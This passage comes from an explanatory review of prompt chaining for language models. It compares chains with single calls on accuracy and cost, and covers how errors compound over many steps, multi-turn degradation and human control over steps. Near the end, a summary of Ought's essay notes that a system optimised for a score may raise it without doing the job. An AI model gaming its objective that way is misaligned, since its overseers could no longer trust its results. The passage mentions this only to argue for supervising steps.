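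*The Sequential Edge* (2025) reports the opposite for larger open models, including GPT-OSS, Qwen3 and Kimi-K2. With the same amount of computation, the models did better when each step refined the previous output than when they used parallel voting. The method also gives more weight in the final vote to answers the model produced with less uncertainty, so it is not a plain review chain. Stronger models may be better at improving earlier work, which would fit Tsui's finding that reasoning models correct far more of their own errors.

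The most direct comparison of a chain with one call on reasoning models comes from Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*. In their chain, one call splits the question into ordered steps, a series of calls works through them, and a last call combines the results. They gave the chain and the single call the same total allowance of reasoning tokens. The models were Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 distillation, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The questions came from FRAMES and from the part of MuSiQue that requires combining four facts. These are average percentages of correct answers across all the models and both sets:

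| Reasoning tokens allowed | One call | Chain | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 37.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 38.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 38.8 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 40.3 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 42.0 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 42.0 |

The chain scored higher only with a budget of 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning in either design. From 1,000 tokens upwards, the single call scored three to four points higher. If anything, the budget rule favoured the chain, because it excluded input tokens. On MuSiQue with a 1,000-token budget, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about twice as much visible reasoning in the chain as in the single call. Even so, it answered 124 of the 1,175 questions correctly only with the single call, and 72 only with the chain.

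A better prompt narrowed debate's one clear lead over a single call. With a budget of 5,000 reasoning tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41.9% on MuSiQue in one call and 47.0% with debate. The single call reached 45.5% when Tran and Kiela added an instruction to identify ambiguities, compare interpretations and choose one before answering. The instruction helped the Gemini models, which otherwise left much of their token budget unused, but it did not consistently help the open models.

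### Can a summary contain more than its source?

Tran and Kiela also offer a theoretical reason to expect one call to win. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single call can read, including its own reasoning, and M the messages that a chain passes on. Since the chain produces M from C, a result called the data processing inequality gives

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary of a timetable cannot reveal more about the right bus than the timetable does. An ideal reader with access to C could always produce M privately and then do whatever the chain does next, so such a reader could never do worse.

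The argument assumes that a model makes full use of its input, which real language models do not. Writing down an intermediate sum adds no information to the question, but it helps a transformer because the model can then build on the result. Similarly, a short, accurate summary can help a model that would lose track of the full text. The inequality shows that a chain can lose information, as happened when Bu and colleagues withheld the original problem, but it does not show that a real model performs better with all the information than with a good selection of it.

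Tran and Kiela accept this limit and tested it by damaging the text that Qwen3-30B received. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single call was still ahead. At 50% the gap had narrowed, and at 70% the chain was clearly better. Blanking out tokens gave a similar pattern, but when they added irrelevant sentences on similar topics, the single call stayed ahead throughout. Long or cluttered input therefore does not by itself justify a chain, at least for these questions. Corruption severe enough to favor the chain is rarer in practice, although a poor scan of a document might come close.

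### Chains against built-in reasoning

Another way to spend more tokens is to turn on a model's own reasoning. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning*, compared this with several chains on Pangu-7B, an open model whose reasoning mode can be switched off. GSM-Hard is a harder relative of GSM8K, and ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions. The table gives percentages of correct answers, and the chains ran with the reasoning mode off:

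| Method | GSM-Hard | ARC-Challenge | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call, reasoning off | 61.71 | 86.86 | 84.15 |
| Plan, then carry out the plan | 63.38 | 79.35 | 92.68 |
| Draft, criticise, revise | 67.78 | 91.81 | 89.02 |
| One call, reasoning on | 65.88 | 90.02 | 95.73 |

The review chain did slightly better than built-in reasoning on two of the tests and much worse on the third. Planning first helped with programming but lowered the science score by 7.5 points, perhaps because there is little to plan when a question has four options. A debate in which one side was assigned to oppose the other did worse than a single call on all three tests, by as much as 13 points.

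With the reasoning mode on, extra calls helped less. The planning chain lost 1.36 points on GSM-Hard, a cooperative debate gained 1.53 on ARC-Challenge, and the review chain lost 4.27 on HumanEval. Li and colleagues conclude that more interaction can add noise once a model reasons well by itself. But they tried only one method per test in this mode, and did not rerun the review chain on the two tests where it had done best.

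In their analysis of token use, the review chain had the highest accuracy on ARC-Challenge with the reasoning mode off, and it used few tokens. Cooperative debate was nearly as accurate but used many more tokens, and adversarial debate used the most, around 70,000 on some questions. Most questions took either 2,000 to 4,000 tokens or 6,000 to 10,000, and the failures were concentrated in the second group. Long runs usually meant the model was stuck. The study did not compare methods at equal token counts or include voting, so it does not show whether the review chain would have beaten a few independent attempts with the same number of tokens.

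Setting equal reasoning budgets is becoming harder. According to Anthropic's current guide, developers can't set a fixed budget of reasoning tokens for Claude models from version 4.7 onwards. They choose an effort level instead, which influences how much the model reasons but doesn't guarantee a number of tokens. They can still cap the total output, but a reply that reaches the cap is cut off. Researchers comparing a chain with one call on these models therefore have to measure how many tokens each used after the run.

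### Reports, contracts and code

Voting only works when answers can match exactly, and two drafts of a report won't. For tasks like report writing, the natural comparison for a chain at equal cost is to run the single prompt again and keep the better result.

Lazarev compared a digest chain with a single prompt, which failed in half of its runs. The chain read the paper abstracts about twice, once to sort them into themes and once to summarise each theme, so a program could run the single prompt twice for roughly the same amount of reading. If the runs fail independently, at least one of the two would succeed 75% of the time. The program would need to recognise a failure, which is fairly easy when the final section is missing and harder when the text is off topic.

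Among the successful runs, the quality was similar. Lazarev compared each digest with one written by an expert, using ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. The chain scored 0.507, and the three successful single-prompt runs averaged 0.486. Even that small difference is hard to attribute to chaining, because the instructions differed. The chain had to keep its five theme summaries and add a short conclusion, while the single prompt required merging all the themes into one analysis and citing individual papers. As published, the single prompt also describes the papers as finance research, although the test used education papers.

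Roegiest and Chitta (2024), in *Answering Questions in Stages*, tested chains on about 200 contract clauses, with answers from lawyers at the contract-software company Zuva. Each question had at least six options, several of which could apply, and an answer counted only if the model chose exactly the right set. In the chain, the first call summarised the clause and the second chose options from the summary without rereading the clause. The table gives percentages of exact matches. For the single prompt, it shows the better of two versions:

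| Question | Model | Single prompt | Chain, general summary | Chain, summary written for the options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change of control | GPT-4o | 49 | 51 | 57 |
| Change of control | GPT-4 Turbo | 55 | 50 | 66 |
| Assignment | GPT-4o | 84 | 73 | 83 |
| Assignment | GPT-4 Turbo | 81 | 84 | 80 |
| Insurance | GPT-4o | 51 | 51 | 58 |
| Insurance | GPT-4 Turbo | 51 | 44 | 54 |
| Force majeure | GPT-4o | 68 | 54 | 68 |
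| Force majeure | GPT-4 Turbo | 73 | 57 | 73 |

Change of control means a takeover of one of the parties, assignment means handing the contract to someone else, and force majeure covers events such as wars and floods that can excuse a breach. When the first call wrote a general summary, the chain often did worse than the single prompt. The chain gained 3 to 11 points on two of the questions when the first call also received the answer options and some legal definitions, which let it keep the details the second call needed.

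The chain did not improve the scores on force majeure. The difficulty was deciding what counted as a utility failure, since the lawyers included phrases such as "problems in procurement of raw materials". Adding an exhaustive list of such phrases raised the scores by only about two points, and a new contract might use a phrase not on the list.

The single prompts asked only for the chosen options, while the chain gave the model the advantage of writing something first. In a small test on the change-of-control question, Roegiest and Chitta had GPT-4o explain each option within one call, and exact matches fell by 15 points because the model chose too many options. This is some evidence for the chain, but they didn't test the obvious alternative, a single prompt that has the model summarise the clause and then choose.

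For code, a sequence of steps can beat voting while using fewer tokens. In *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026), Qwen-3 8B solved 83.5% of the HumanEval tasks with one chain-of-thought call and 83.7% by voting over five samples. A short workflow called OneFlow scored 87.0% with fewer than half as many tokens as the five samples. Running the same steps as one continuing conversation, in which each call could read everything before it, barely changed OneFlow's score (87.4%) and raised that of AFlow, a longer workflow, from 86.8% to 90.5%. Keeping the steps' contexts separate therefore did not help here.

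### When one instruction multiplies the cost

Two methods that make the same number of calls can still use very different numbers of tokens. Weinberger and Hozez (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, varied the user's instruction to a coding agent while keeping the task and its tests the same. Telling the agent to develop several approaches, compare them and implement the best one multiplied its reasoning tokens by 2.4 to 7.4 across six open models. The agent succeeded in 96.5% of runs with the ordinary prompt and in 95.2% of the 878 runs with the longer instruction. Most of the extra reasoning went into plans that the agent worked out and then dropped.

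The tasks were mostly easy for these models, which left little room for improvement. An apparent gain of 4.8 points on the harder ones shrank to 0.4 on held-out runs. Few of the tasks involved a real design choice, where comparing approaches might matter more. The experiment tested prompt wording rather than separate calls, so it isn't evidence against chains. But it does mean that researchers can't assume two methods cost the same just because they make the same number of calls. Repeating the task word for word hardly changed the cost, so the extra cost came from what the instruction asked for, not its length.

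### What four calls cost

Suppose a single call reads a 10,000-token document and writes a 2,000-token analysis of it. A chain of four calls could write the same 2,000 tokens, 500 per call, and reread the document and all earlier outputs each time. It would then read 10,000, 10,500, 11,000 and 11,500 tokens, or 43,000 in total.

Rereading is cheaper with prompt caching, in which the provider stores its calculations for the start of a prompt and reuses them when a later prompt begins with the same text. Weinberger and Hozez give a billing formula for this case:

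cost = p_U · U + p_R · R + p_W · W + p_O · O

Here U is the number of uncached input tokens, R the number of tokens read from the cache, W the number written to the cache, O the number of output tokens, and each p the matching price. Prices vary by model and provider, so the figures below assume hypothetical prices per million tokens of $3 for uncached input, $0.30 for cache reads, $3.75 for cache writes, and $15 for output.

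| | One call | Four calls | Four calls with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary input | 10,000 | 43,000 | 3,000 |
| Written to cache | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Read from cache | 0 | 0 | 30,000 |
| Output | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Cost | $0.060 | $0.159 | $0.0855 |

Caching reduces the cost of the chain from 2.65 times that of the single call to about 1.4 times. The document has to come first in every prompt for this to work, because any difference before it would prevent the provider from reusing the stored calculations. Leaving the document out of the later calls would be cheaper still, at $0.069, but isolating the steps in this way risks reducing accuracy.

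The real difference may be larger, because each prompt must also include instructions and worked examples. *Evaluating large language model performance and reliability in scoring picture description tasks* identifies these as a major cost of chaining in psychological testing. A reasoning model may also reason through the document again in every call, and providers generally charge for that reasoning as output.

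These prices determine how many runs of the single prompt to compare with each chain. The $0.159 spent on the uncached chain would pay for two runs, with money left over. If the provider charged for the document only once when sampling several replies, as Wang and colleagues assume, the same money would buy four replies. The cached chain costs less than two full calls at the ordinary price.

A chain also takes longer than a single call when both write 2,000 tokens. If the model writes 50 tokens a second and takes two seconds to start each reply, the single call takes 42 seconds and the chain takes 48. Chains that write more take much longer. In Prajapati and Mohite's tests on a single computer, the average GSM8K problem took 4.7 seconds with the direct prompt, 6.5 with two calls and 30.4 with five. Independent samples can run in parallel only if there is enough hardware. In *Rethinking the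 Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, five samples took 17.4 seconds on average and one took 2.6.

### When the extra cost is worth paying

Weinberger and Hozez recommend comparing methods by their cost per successful task, which is the average cost divided by the success rate. The uncached chain in the example costs 2.65 times as much as the single call, so even if the chain always succeeded, its cost per success could be lower only if the single call succeeded less than 38% of the time.

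That measure leaves out the harm a wrong answer does. Suppose the chain raises accuracy from 80% to 85% and costs an extra $0.099 per document. Each additional correct answer then costs $1.98, or $0.51 with caching. Two dollars is trivial to pay to avoid missing a termination clause in a contract, but far too much to pay for each additional comment sorted correctly in a set of a million customer comments.

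With fine-tuning, a developer pays for the examples and training at the start, and can then use one call per document. If, again hypothetically, the whole project cost $1,000 and the tuned model did as well as the chain at the same price per token, fine-tuning would pay for itself after about 10,000 documents, or about 39,000 if the chain used caching. A chain is usually cheaper to start with, particularly while the task is still changing, because a developer can edit a prompt in minutes but would have to repeat the training.

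### How Anthropic's advice changed

In a 2025 guide, Anthropic argued that chaining improves accuracy because each subtask "gets Claude's full attention". In an example from the guide, a single prompt asked Claude to review a software contract and draft an email to the vendor with concerns and proposed changes, but the email left out the proposed changes. In the chained version, the first call listed the risks, the second wrote the email with specific changes, and the third reviewed its tone and clarity. Anthropic chose this one example to illustrate the benefit of chaining, and a clearer single prompt might also have prevented the omission.

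The late-2026 guide still describes a review chain as the most common pattern, but its reason for separate calls is now that they let developers log, evaluate or branch at each step. It also recommends general instructions over detailed plans, because Claude's reasoning "frequently exceeds what a human would prescribe".

Both times, Anthropic was describing its own models and gave no measurements comparing a chain with a single prompt. On factual questions, its newer advice does agree with Tran and Kiela's results and with the small gains Madhwal and colleagues found when they gave GPT-5.1 a correct decomposition. There is less evidence about long documents and open-ended writing, where few studies have matched both the instructions and the cost.

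## Why do errors build up in long chains, and what limits them?

When every call in a chain depends on the one before, one wrong output can spoil everything after it. Even if each step is right 95% of the time, a chain of 20 steps fails more often than it succeeds.

### Multiplying the chances

Suppose a chain has n steps and each is right with probability p. Suppose also that errors in different steps are independent and that nothing repairs an error once it has happened. The first two steps are both right with probability p × p, the first three with probability p × p × p, and so on, which gives

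chance that the whole chain is right = pⁿ

With p = 0.95 and n = 20, the chance is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find H, the number of steps at which the chance of success falls to s:

H = ln s / ln p

For s = 0.5, H is about 14 steps when p is 95%, 69 steps when p is 99% and 693 steps when p is 99.9%. Raising p from 95% to 99% adds only four percentage points on a test of single steps, but it makes the workable chain about five times as long.

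The formula uses only the average error rate, but a chain's success rate also depends on how the errors are spread across steps and inputs. A 20-step chain with an average step accuracy of 95% never works if one step always fails and the other 19 always succeed. It works 95% of the time if every step fails on the same 5% of inputs, such as scans too poor to read. If the errors are independent, it works about 36% of the time.

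Some errors also don't affect the final answer. In the train problem, an arrival time that was ten minutes too late still led to the right bus. A later step may also repair an error if its context contains enough information. If half of all errors are harmless or repaired, the 20-step chain succeeds about 60% of the time. Because the accuracy of the separate steps doesn't determine how often a particular chain succeeds, the only way to find out is to run the whole chain on questions with known answers.

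### Voting at every step

A program can make each step more reliable by running it three times and keeping the answer that at least two of the runs agree on. If the runs err independently, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

where the first term covers three right answers and the second covers exactly two. This raises 0.95 to about 0.993, and the 20-step chain then succeeds about 86% of the time. It takes 60 calls instead of 20, or about 42 if the program skips the third call whenever the first two agree.

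Voting at each step works better than voting only on the final answers. Running the whole chain three times also takes 60 calls, but each run has only a 36% chance of being right, so at least two are right only 29% of the time. Even a judge that always picked out a right answer when one of the three runs produced it would succeed only 74% of the time.

Checking a step in code can be cheaper still. Suppose the code catches every error and the program then repeats the step once:

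| Method for 20 steps, each right 95% of the time | Average number of calls | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| One run, no checks | 20 | 36% |
| Three whole runs and a perfect judge | 60 | 74% |
| Three tries at each step and a majority vote | 60 | 86% |
| A perfect check at each step and one retry | 21 | 95% |

Few real checks catch every error. One that catches only half the errors raises the chance of success to about 59%, which is still worthwhile if the check takes almost no resources to run.

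Voting and retrying both depend on errors being at least partly random. If the model usually makes the same mistake at a step, voting makes an error there more likely, as it does for final answers.

### A million moves without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, applied step-by-step voting to an extremely long task, the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. In earlier tests, leading models that wrote out the full list of moves usually succeeded with up to five or six disks but almost always failed with more.

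In Meyerson and colleagues' chain, the model made one move per call. The prompt contained the rules, the previous move, the current position of every disk and a procedure for choosing the next move. If the previous move had not moved the smallest disk, the model had to move it one peg clockwise. Otherwise, the model had to make the only legal move that didn't involve the smallest disk. The model returned its move and the resulting position, and the program put these, but no earlier history, into the next prompt.

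The program kept sampling replies until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. In the worst case, all the wrong votes go to the same alternative, and the right answer wins a step with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

The chance of getting every step right is the chance of getting one step right, raised to the power of the number of steps. If single replies are right 99.9% of the time, a million-step chain without voting has practically no chance of finishing without an error. Requiring the winning answer at each step to lead by two votes raises that chance to about 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only a few more votes per step.

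Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without built-in reasoning, because they estimated that it would be by far the cheapest for this job of the commercial models they had tested. All 1,048,575 moves in the chain were correct.

The program also rejected replies that exceeded 750 tokens or broke the required format, since these were signs of confusion, and requested new ones. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with around 0.1% for shorter ones. In one case, the model treated disk 2 as movable although disk 1 was on top of it. This gave it three apparently legal moves instead of the one described in the instructions, and its reasoning looped until it reached a limit of 2,048 tokens.

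Long replies were too rare to affect the average error rate much. Discarding suspect replies mainly helped on steps where the model tended to repeat its mistake. If errors had been independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two steps. They were both wrong far more often when the program tried to repair badly formatted replies instead of rejecting them.

Even with these precautions, one step took 18 votes. A peg held a stack of disks from 14 at the bottom to 2 at the top, and the prompt listed them in that order. In several replies, the model mistook the first number in the list for the top disk and so chose an illegal move. The correct move eventually won the vote, but if the model had misread the list slightly more often, the whole run would have failed.

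The puzzle suited this method unusually well. The researchers supplied a correct procedure, so no call had to work out a plan. A short list of disks described everything the next call needed. Each step had exactly one right answer, so code could count matching votes, and the steps were about equally hard. The researchers could also estimate the error rate beforehand, because they could calculate the right answer to any step. A contract review has none of these properties. The puzzle also doesn't require a language model, since a short computer program can solve it.

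Meyerson and colleagues say they tested whether models can carry out a known plan, not whether they can find one. In a smaller experiment, they had GPT-4.1 mini choose how to split up multiplication problems and vote on both the splits and the results. With enough votes, it solved all the problems with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. This is some evidence that voting can also work when the model does the splitting, although arithmetic has exact answers.

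### When the error rate rises along the way

The formula pⁿ assumes that the last step is as reliable as the first. Sinha and colleagues tested this assumption with a task in which each step is very easy on its own. The first prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. In each turn, the user names a word, and the model must add its number to a running total and reply with only the new total. All earlier totals stay in the context.

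Most of the models got the first total right almost every time. But the best model in the main comparison, Qwen3-32B, still made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on. A turn counted as correct if the model added properly to its previous total, even when that total was wrong, so carrying forward earlier errors cannot explain the fall.

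To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the earlier totals was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The largest models they tested this way, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect when the history was fully correct, but their accuracy fell as the share of wrong totals rose. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. They think it happens because training teaches a model to produce a likely continuation of its context, and another mistake is likely after a series of mistakes.

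Larger models handled long histories better but were no less prone to self-conditioning. Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on did not show the effect, even when every earlier total was wrong. The software had removed their reasoning from previous turns, and their new reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers.

For models without reasoning, the best remedy was to keep only the most recent turns in the context. Asking a model to check its previous total before continuing helped Gemma 3 models at first, but the checks filled their context sooner, and accuracy then collapsed. Qwen3 models with reasoning gained almost nothing from the checks and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while doing them.

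Voting worked very well for Meyerson and colleagues but brought only a slight improvement in the running-total test. Sinha and colleagues gave Gemma-3-12B enough parallel samples to use as many tokens as chain-of-thought would, and chain-of-thought did much better. The results probably differ because in the Hanoi chain the model could write out its working before each move and received none of its earlier mistakes, whereas in the running-total test every sample had to answer immediately from the same history, errors included.

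Errors may also become more frequent within a single long call. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, had 12 models rearrange up to 16 items into a target order by swapping neighbours. Accuracy dropped below 50% on puzzles that needed between 19 and 31 swaps, depending on the model. The researchers describe the decline with an error rate that starts at ε and grows by g with each step, so that the chance of m correct steps is at most

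exp(−εm − gm(m + 1)/2)

For GPT-4o, the formula uses an ε of 2% and a g of 0.1 percentage points. At 30 steps it gives 34%, which matches the measured accuracy, whereas a constant 2% error rate would give about 55%. Both values were chosen to fit the accuracy figures, and the errors were not measured step by step, so the match is weaker support for the formula than it looks.

The limit of 19 to 31 steps is not general. In Sinha and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 added up 2,176 numbers in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, although a transformer can partly do addition in parallel. Tools can also help. On puzzles that needed more than 20 swaps, Guo and colleagues found that the models solved 17% to 42% alone and 76% to 94% when they could call an exact solver. The solver worked out the entire answer, so these figures show the most that a tool could contribute. Most of the remaining failures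 came from passing information to and from the solver, which a chain can check in code.

### Instructions that arrive in pieces

A model's earlier replies can mislead it even when each was reasonable at the time. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, simulated more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models. They started with 600 complete instructions for six tasks: writing code, querying databases, calling software tools, solving maths problems, captioning tables and summarising documents. They split each into pieces, and another language model played a user who revealed at most one piece per turn.

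In one maths problem, the user first asks how long Jay will need to prepare for a snowball fight. In later turns, the user adds that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, needs 60, and loses two every 15 minutes to melting. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will probably give three hours instead of the correct five.

The models performed 39% worse on average than when they received the original instruction in one message, and every model did worse on every task. When they received all the pieces together as a list, they kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the loss.

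The models mainly became less reliable. Laban and Hayashi ran each conversation ten times and compared the best and worst results. Scores near the top of the range fell by 16%, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. The models could often still do the task, but whether they did depended heavily on how the conversation happened to go.

The transcripts suggest several reasons. Models tended to propose a full solution too early, filling the gaps with assumptions, and then kept building on it after new information contradicted it. They gave too much weight to the first and last turns and too little to those in between. They also wrote long replies containing assumptions that they later treated as the user's requirements. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others. This is consistent with Sinha and colleagues' finding that reasoning prevents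 self-conditioning, because each turn in the running-total task was a complete instruction that left nothing to guess.

The 39% comes from Laban and Hayashi's conversations, in which the first call lacked information it needed and the model did not know that more was coming. It does not measure the effect of splitting work into several prompts, though it is sometimes quoted as evidence against doing so. The designer of a chain normally has the whole task from the start, can give each call a question it can answer, and decides which earlier outputs to pass on. Laban and Hayashi distinguish their conversations from "episodic" ones, in which each turn sets a subtask that can stand alone, and they say that models do better on those. A designed chain is closer to the episodic kind, and it has the same problem only if an early call has to guess at requirements or if every draft stays in the context.

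### Should earlier replies stay in the context?

Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, repeated the maths part of this test, keeping all the user's messages but replacing each of the model's replies with a short placeholder. Accuracy partly recovered. In some of the conversations that improved, the model had invented a detail and carried it through several turns. In another, faulty reasoning from an early reply had led it to conclude that the problem was impossible.

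They then took 350 real conversations with chatbots, generated new replies with four models, and had GPT-5 compare the results. Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often produced answers as good as those based on the full history, while using about an eighth of the context. Removing the replies lowered quality somewhat, and removing the user's messages as well lowered it a lot. Some messages make no sense without the reply they refer to, such as a complaint that "the second one is not working", but 36.4% of users' messages after the first needed no history.

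The researchers call it context pollution when something from an earlier reply wrongly carries over into a later one. In one example, a user received code for plotting data with a method called UMAP, then asked for a different method, t-SNE. The model reused a setting from the UMAP code, which introduced a bug. A language model classified 729 of GPT-5.2's replies and labeled 104 of them, about 14%, as having some kind of context pollution.

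To test whether the length of the history caused the errors, Huang, Choshen and colleagues replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and generated the flagged replies again. In the three most common categories, all 96 cases of pollution disappeared. This suggests that the cause was the content of the earlier replies, not their length. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had also regenerated the flagged replies with the original history, since some of the errors might have disappeared on a second attempt.

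When a system searches documents during the conversation, the search can go wrong too. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) ran 1.5 million simulated conversations with ten models and several search methods. They used 750 questions that require combining facts from different documents, and again revealed each question piece by piece. Answer quality fell by 11.7% on average when the search used all the user's messages so far, and by 16.3% when it used only the latest one. Variation between runs of the same question increased by 47%.

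Handa and Azad also tested the pieces as a single list, which let them separate the effect of rewording from the effect of conversation. Ordinary keyword search lost a lot of accuracy from the rewording alone, then regained part of it in conversation because each new turn triggered another search. Methods that first had a language model pick out the names and keywords in the question were less sensitive to rewording. But even when the search found every document needed for both versions of a question, answers in the conversation scored 11.6 points lower on a measure of overlap with the correct answer.

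Losses differed between models. Gemma-4-31B lost only 0.7 points on average. Llama-3.3-70B started 5.1 points ahead of it but ended up at about the same level. Tests with complete questions would have favoured the Llama model and would not have revealed its larger loss.

### What the next call should receive

These results are compatible with Bu and colleagues' finding that later calls often need the original problem, because the text that does harm in these studies is mostly the model's own earlier attempts, not the task itself. A chain can repeat the task and leave out those attempts. Each Hanoi prompt, for example, gave the full rules and procedure, the current position, and only the last of the preceding moves.

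Laban and Hayashi's tests of restating the task point the same way. They tried two methods on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, using four of the six tasks. One added a final message that repeated all the pieces of the instruction, and the other repeated the earlier pieces in every turn. These are the average scores:

| What the model received | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The original instruction in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
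| All the pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, all repeated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| One piece per turn, earlier ones repeated every time | 61.8 | 65.3 |

Restating the task helped but did not restore the original performance. With the final reminder, GPT-4o had the same task information as when it received all the pieces in one message, yet it scored 14 points lower. The main difference is that its own earlier replies were still in the context. A program that collects a user's requirements over several turns should therefore get better results by putting them into a fresh call than by adding a reminder to the old conversation. In Handa and Azad's tests, restating the earlier pieces fully restored performance, but only with the search methods least sensitive to rewording.

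A fresh context also removes evidence that could expose an error. If the position passed to the next Hanoi call had been wrong, that call would have had no earlier moves to compare it with, just as the second call in the train problem could not have noticed a wrong arrival time. The less history a chain passes on, the more it depends on checking each output before it goes into the next prompt. Meyerson and colleagues' program did some of this checking in code by rejecting any position that did not contain each of the 20 disks exactly once. That check would catch a lost or duplicated disk but not an illegal move, so the chain also needed the votes.

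## How far can a user steer the reasoning through a chain?

People can intervene at several points in a chain. In the train problem, a developer could add an instruction to the first prompt, such as allowing five minutes for the walk to the bus stop. A traveller who knows the train is an hour late could change the first output from 17:25 to 18:25, and the second call should then choose the 19:20 bus. The developer could also reorder the steps, or write code that, if the last bus has left, skips the second call and returns a taxi firm's number. With some models, people can even write a sentence into the reasoning of a single call.

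Some of these controls are certain to take effect, and others are not. If code skips a call, the call does not happen, and if the program puts 18:25 into the second prompt, the second call receives 18:25. An instruction only makes some replies more likely, so the model may still leave out the five-minute walk. An edit is in between, because it fixes what the next call receives but not what the model does with it. If the second prompt also includes the departure time and journey length, the model may work out 17:25 again and use that instead of the edited time, though an isolated context makes this less likely.

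### Twenty people and two interfaces

In the study that introduced the name "chaining", Wu and colleagues tested whether chains gave people more control over a model. They recruited 20 people at a large software company, none of them machine-learning specialists. Each person did one task twice, once with a chain and once with a single text box called the Sandbox, which resembled the standard GPT-3 interface of the time. Both used Google's 137-billion-parameter LaMDA model.

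One task was to turn blunt feedback on a colleague's presentation into a friendly paragraph with suggestions. The chain split the feedback into separate problems, suggested improvements for each, and combined everything. The other task was to make English-French flashcards for a trip to Paris. Its chain listed situations a traveller might meet, wrote English sentences for each, and translated them. Participants could edit any intermediate output and, at the end, the chain itself.

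Participants rated their control at 6.2 out of 7 with the chain and 4.5 with the Sandbox. On average, 51% of runs in the Sandbox repeated the previous one unchanged in the hope of a better result, compared with 36% in the chain. When people did intervene, they refined the model's text 77% of the time in the chain but 41% in the Sandbox, where they more often deleted the output and started again. Two raters then compared each person's two results without knowing which interface had produced them. One preferred the chain's result in 17 of the 20 pairs (85%) and the other in 16 (80%).

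Chaining helped partly because users could change one step without disturbing the rest. Four people making flashcards raised the model's randomness for the steps that generated ideas and lowered it for the translation step. Nobody did this in the Sandbox. Another participant tried to copy the whole chain into one long Sandbox prompt and became "very nervous to edit anything", because any change might affect everything that followed.

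It's unclear from the study how much of this was due to chaining, because the interface changed too. The chain came with a flow chart, separate boxes for each output and a plan the researchers had designed for the task. Four of the ten people making flashcards used the Sandbox only as a translator, although its default prompts showed that the model could write the sentences too. A Sandbox with a written checklist might have closed some of the gap. The ratings measure how much control people felt they had, which may differ from how reliably the model did what they wanted.

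Chains also had drawbacks. Nine participants found them more complex and harder to learn, and four found it difficult to tell how an edit in the middle would affect the final result. Three preferred the Sandbox for trying things out. And LaMDA was much weaker than today's models, which could probably do either task well in one call.

### Supervising steps instead of results

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun made a more ambitious case for visible steps in a 2022 essay for Ought, the organisation that developed the research assistant Elicit. They distinguished outcome-based AI systems from process-based ones. In an outcome-based system, developers adjust the whole system until its final results score well. In a process-based system, developers divide the work into steps that people understand, and judge each step by whether it is the right thing to do.

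Suppose someone asks whether iron supplements would help them. An outcome-based system might learn to give answers that users rate highly. A process-based one would search for studies, check whether the participants in each were similar to that person, look for bias, discard the weak studies and summarise the rest. A reader could trust the answer because the procedure was sound, much as engineers trusted the plan for deploying the James Webb Space Telescope before anyone had seen it work.

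Stuhlmüller and Byun gave two reasons to prefer this. First, some of the most important questions, such as how a policy will turn out in 30 years, have no outcomes to learn from, or none that arrive in time. Second, a system optimised for a score may find ways to raise it without doing the job, which becomes more dangerous as systems become more capable. The essay is mainly about how to train and build AI systems, but a prompt chain can apply the same idea to a fixed model, as long as someone examines the steps.

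### Finding the step that failed

In *Iterated Decomposition*, published the following year, Ought tried this on research papers. The researchers started with a simple chain, ran it on papers for which they had the correct answers, and examined the failures in a program that showed the input and output of every call. They then changed the faulty step's prompt or split the step further, and ran the chain again.

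In one task, the chain had to determine whether a medical trial used a placebo and, if so, describe it. The first version picked the most relevant paragraph of the paper and asked GPT-3 to answer from it. It misclassified 14 trials, and all 14 had in fact used a placebo. Each time, the first step had failed to select the paragraph that most clearly mentioned it. The researchers therefore had the model answer from each paragraph separately and then combined the answers. They also added a second line of reasoning based on the groups in each trial. To describe the placebo, the new chain drew on several paragraphs instead of one. These are percentages of correct answers on papers held back for testing:

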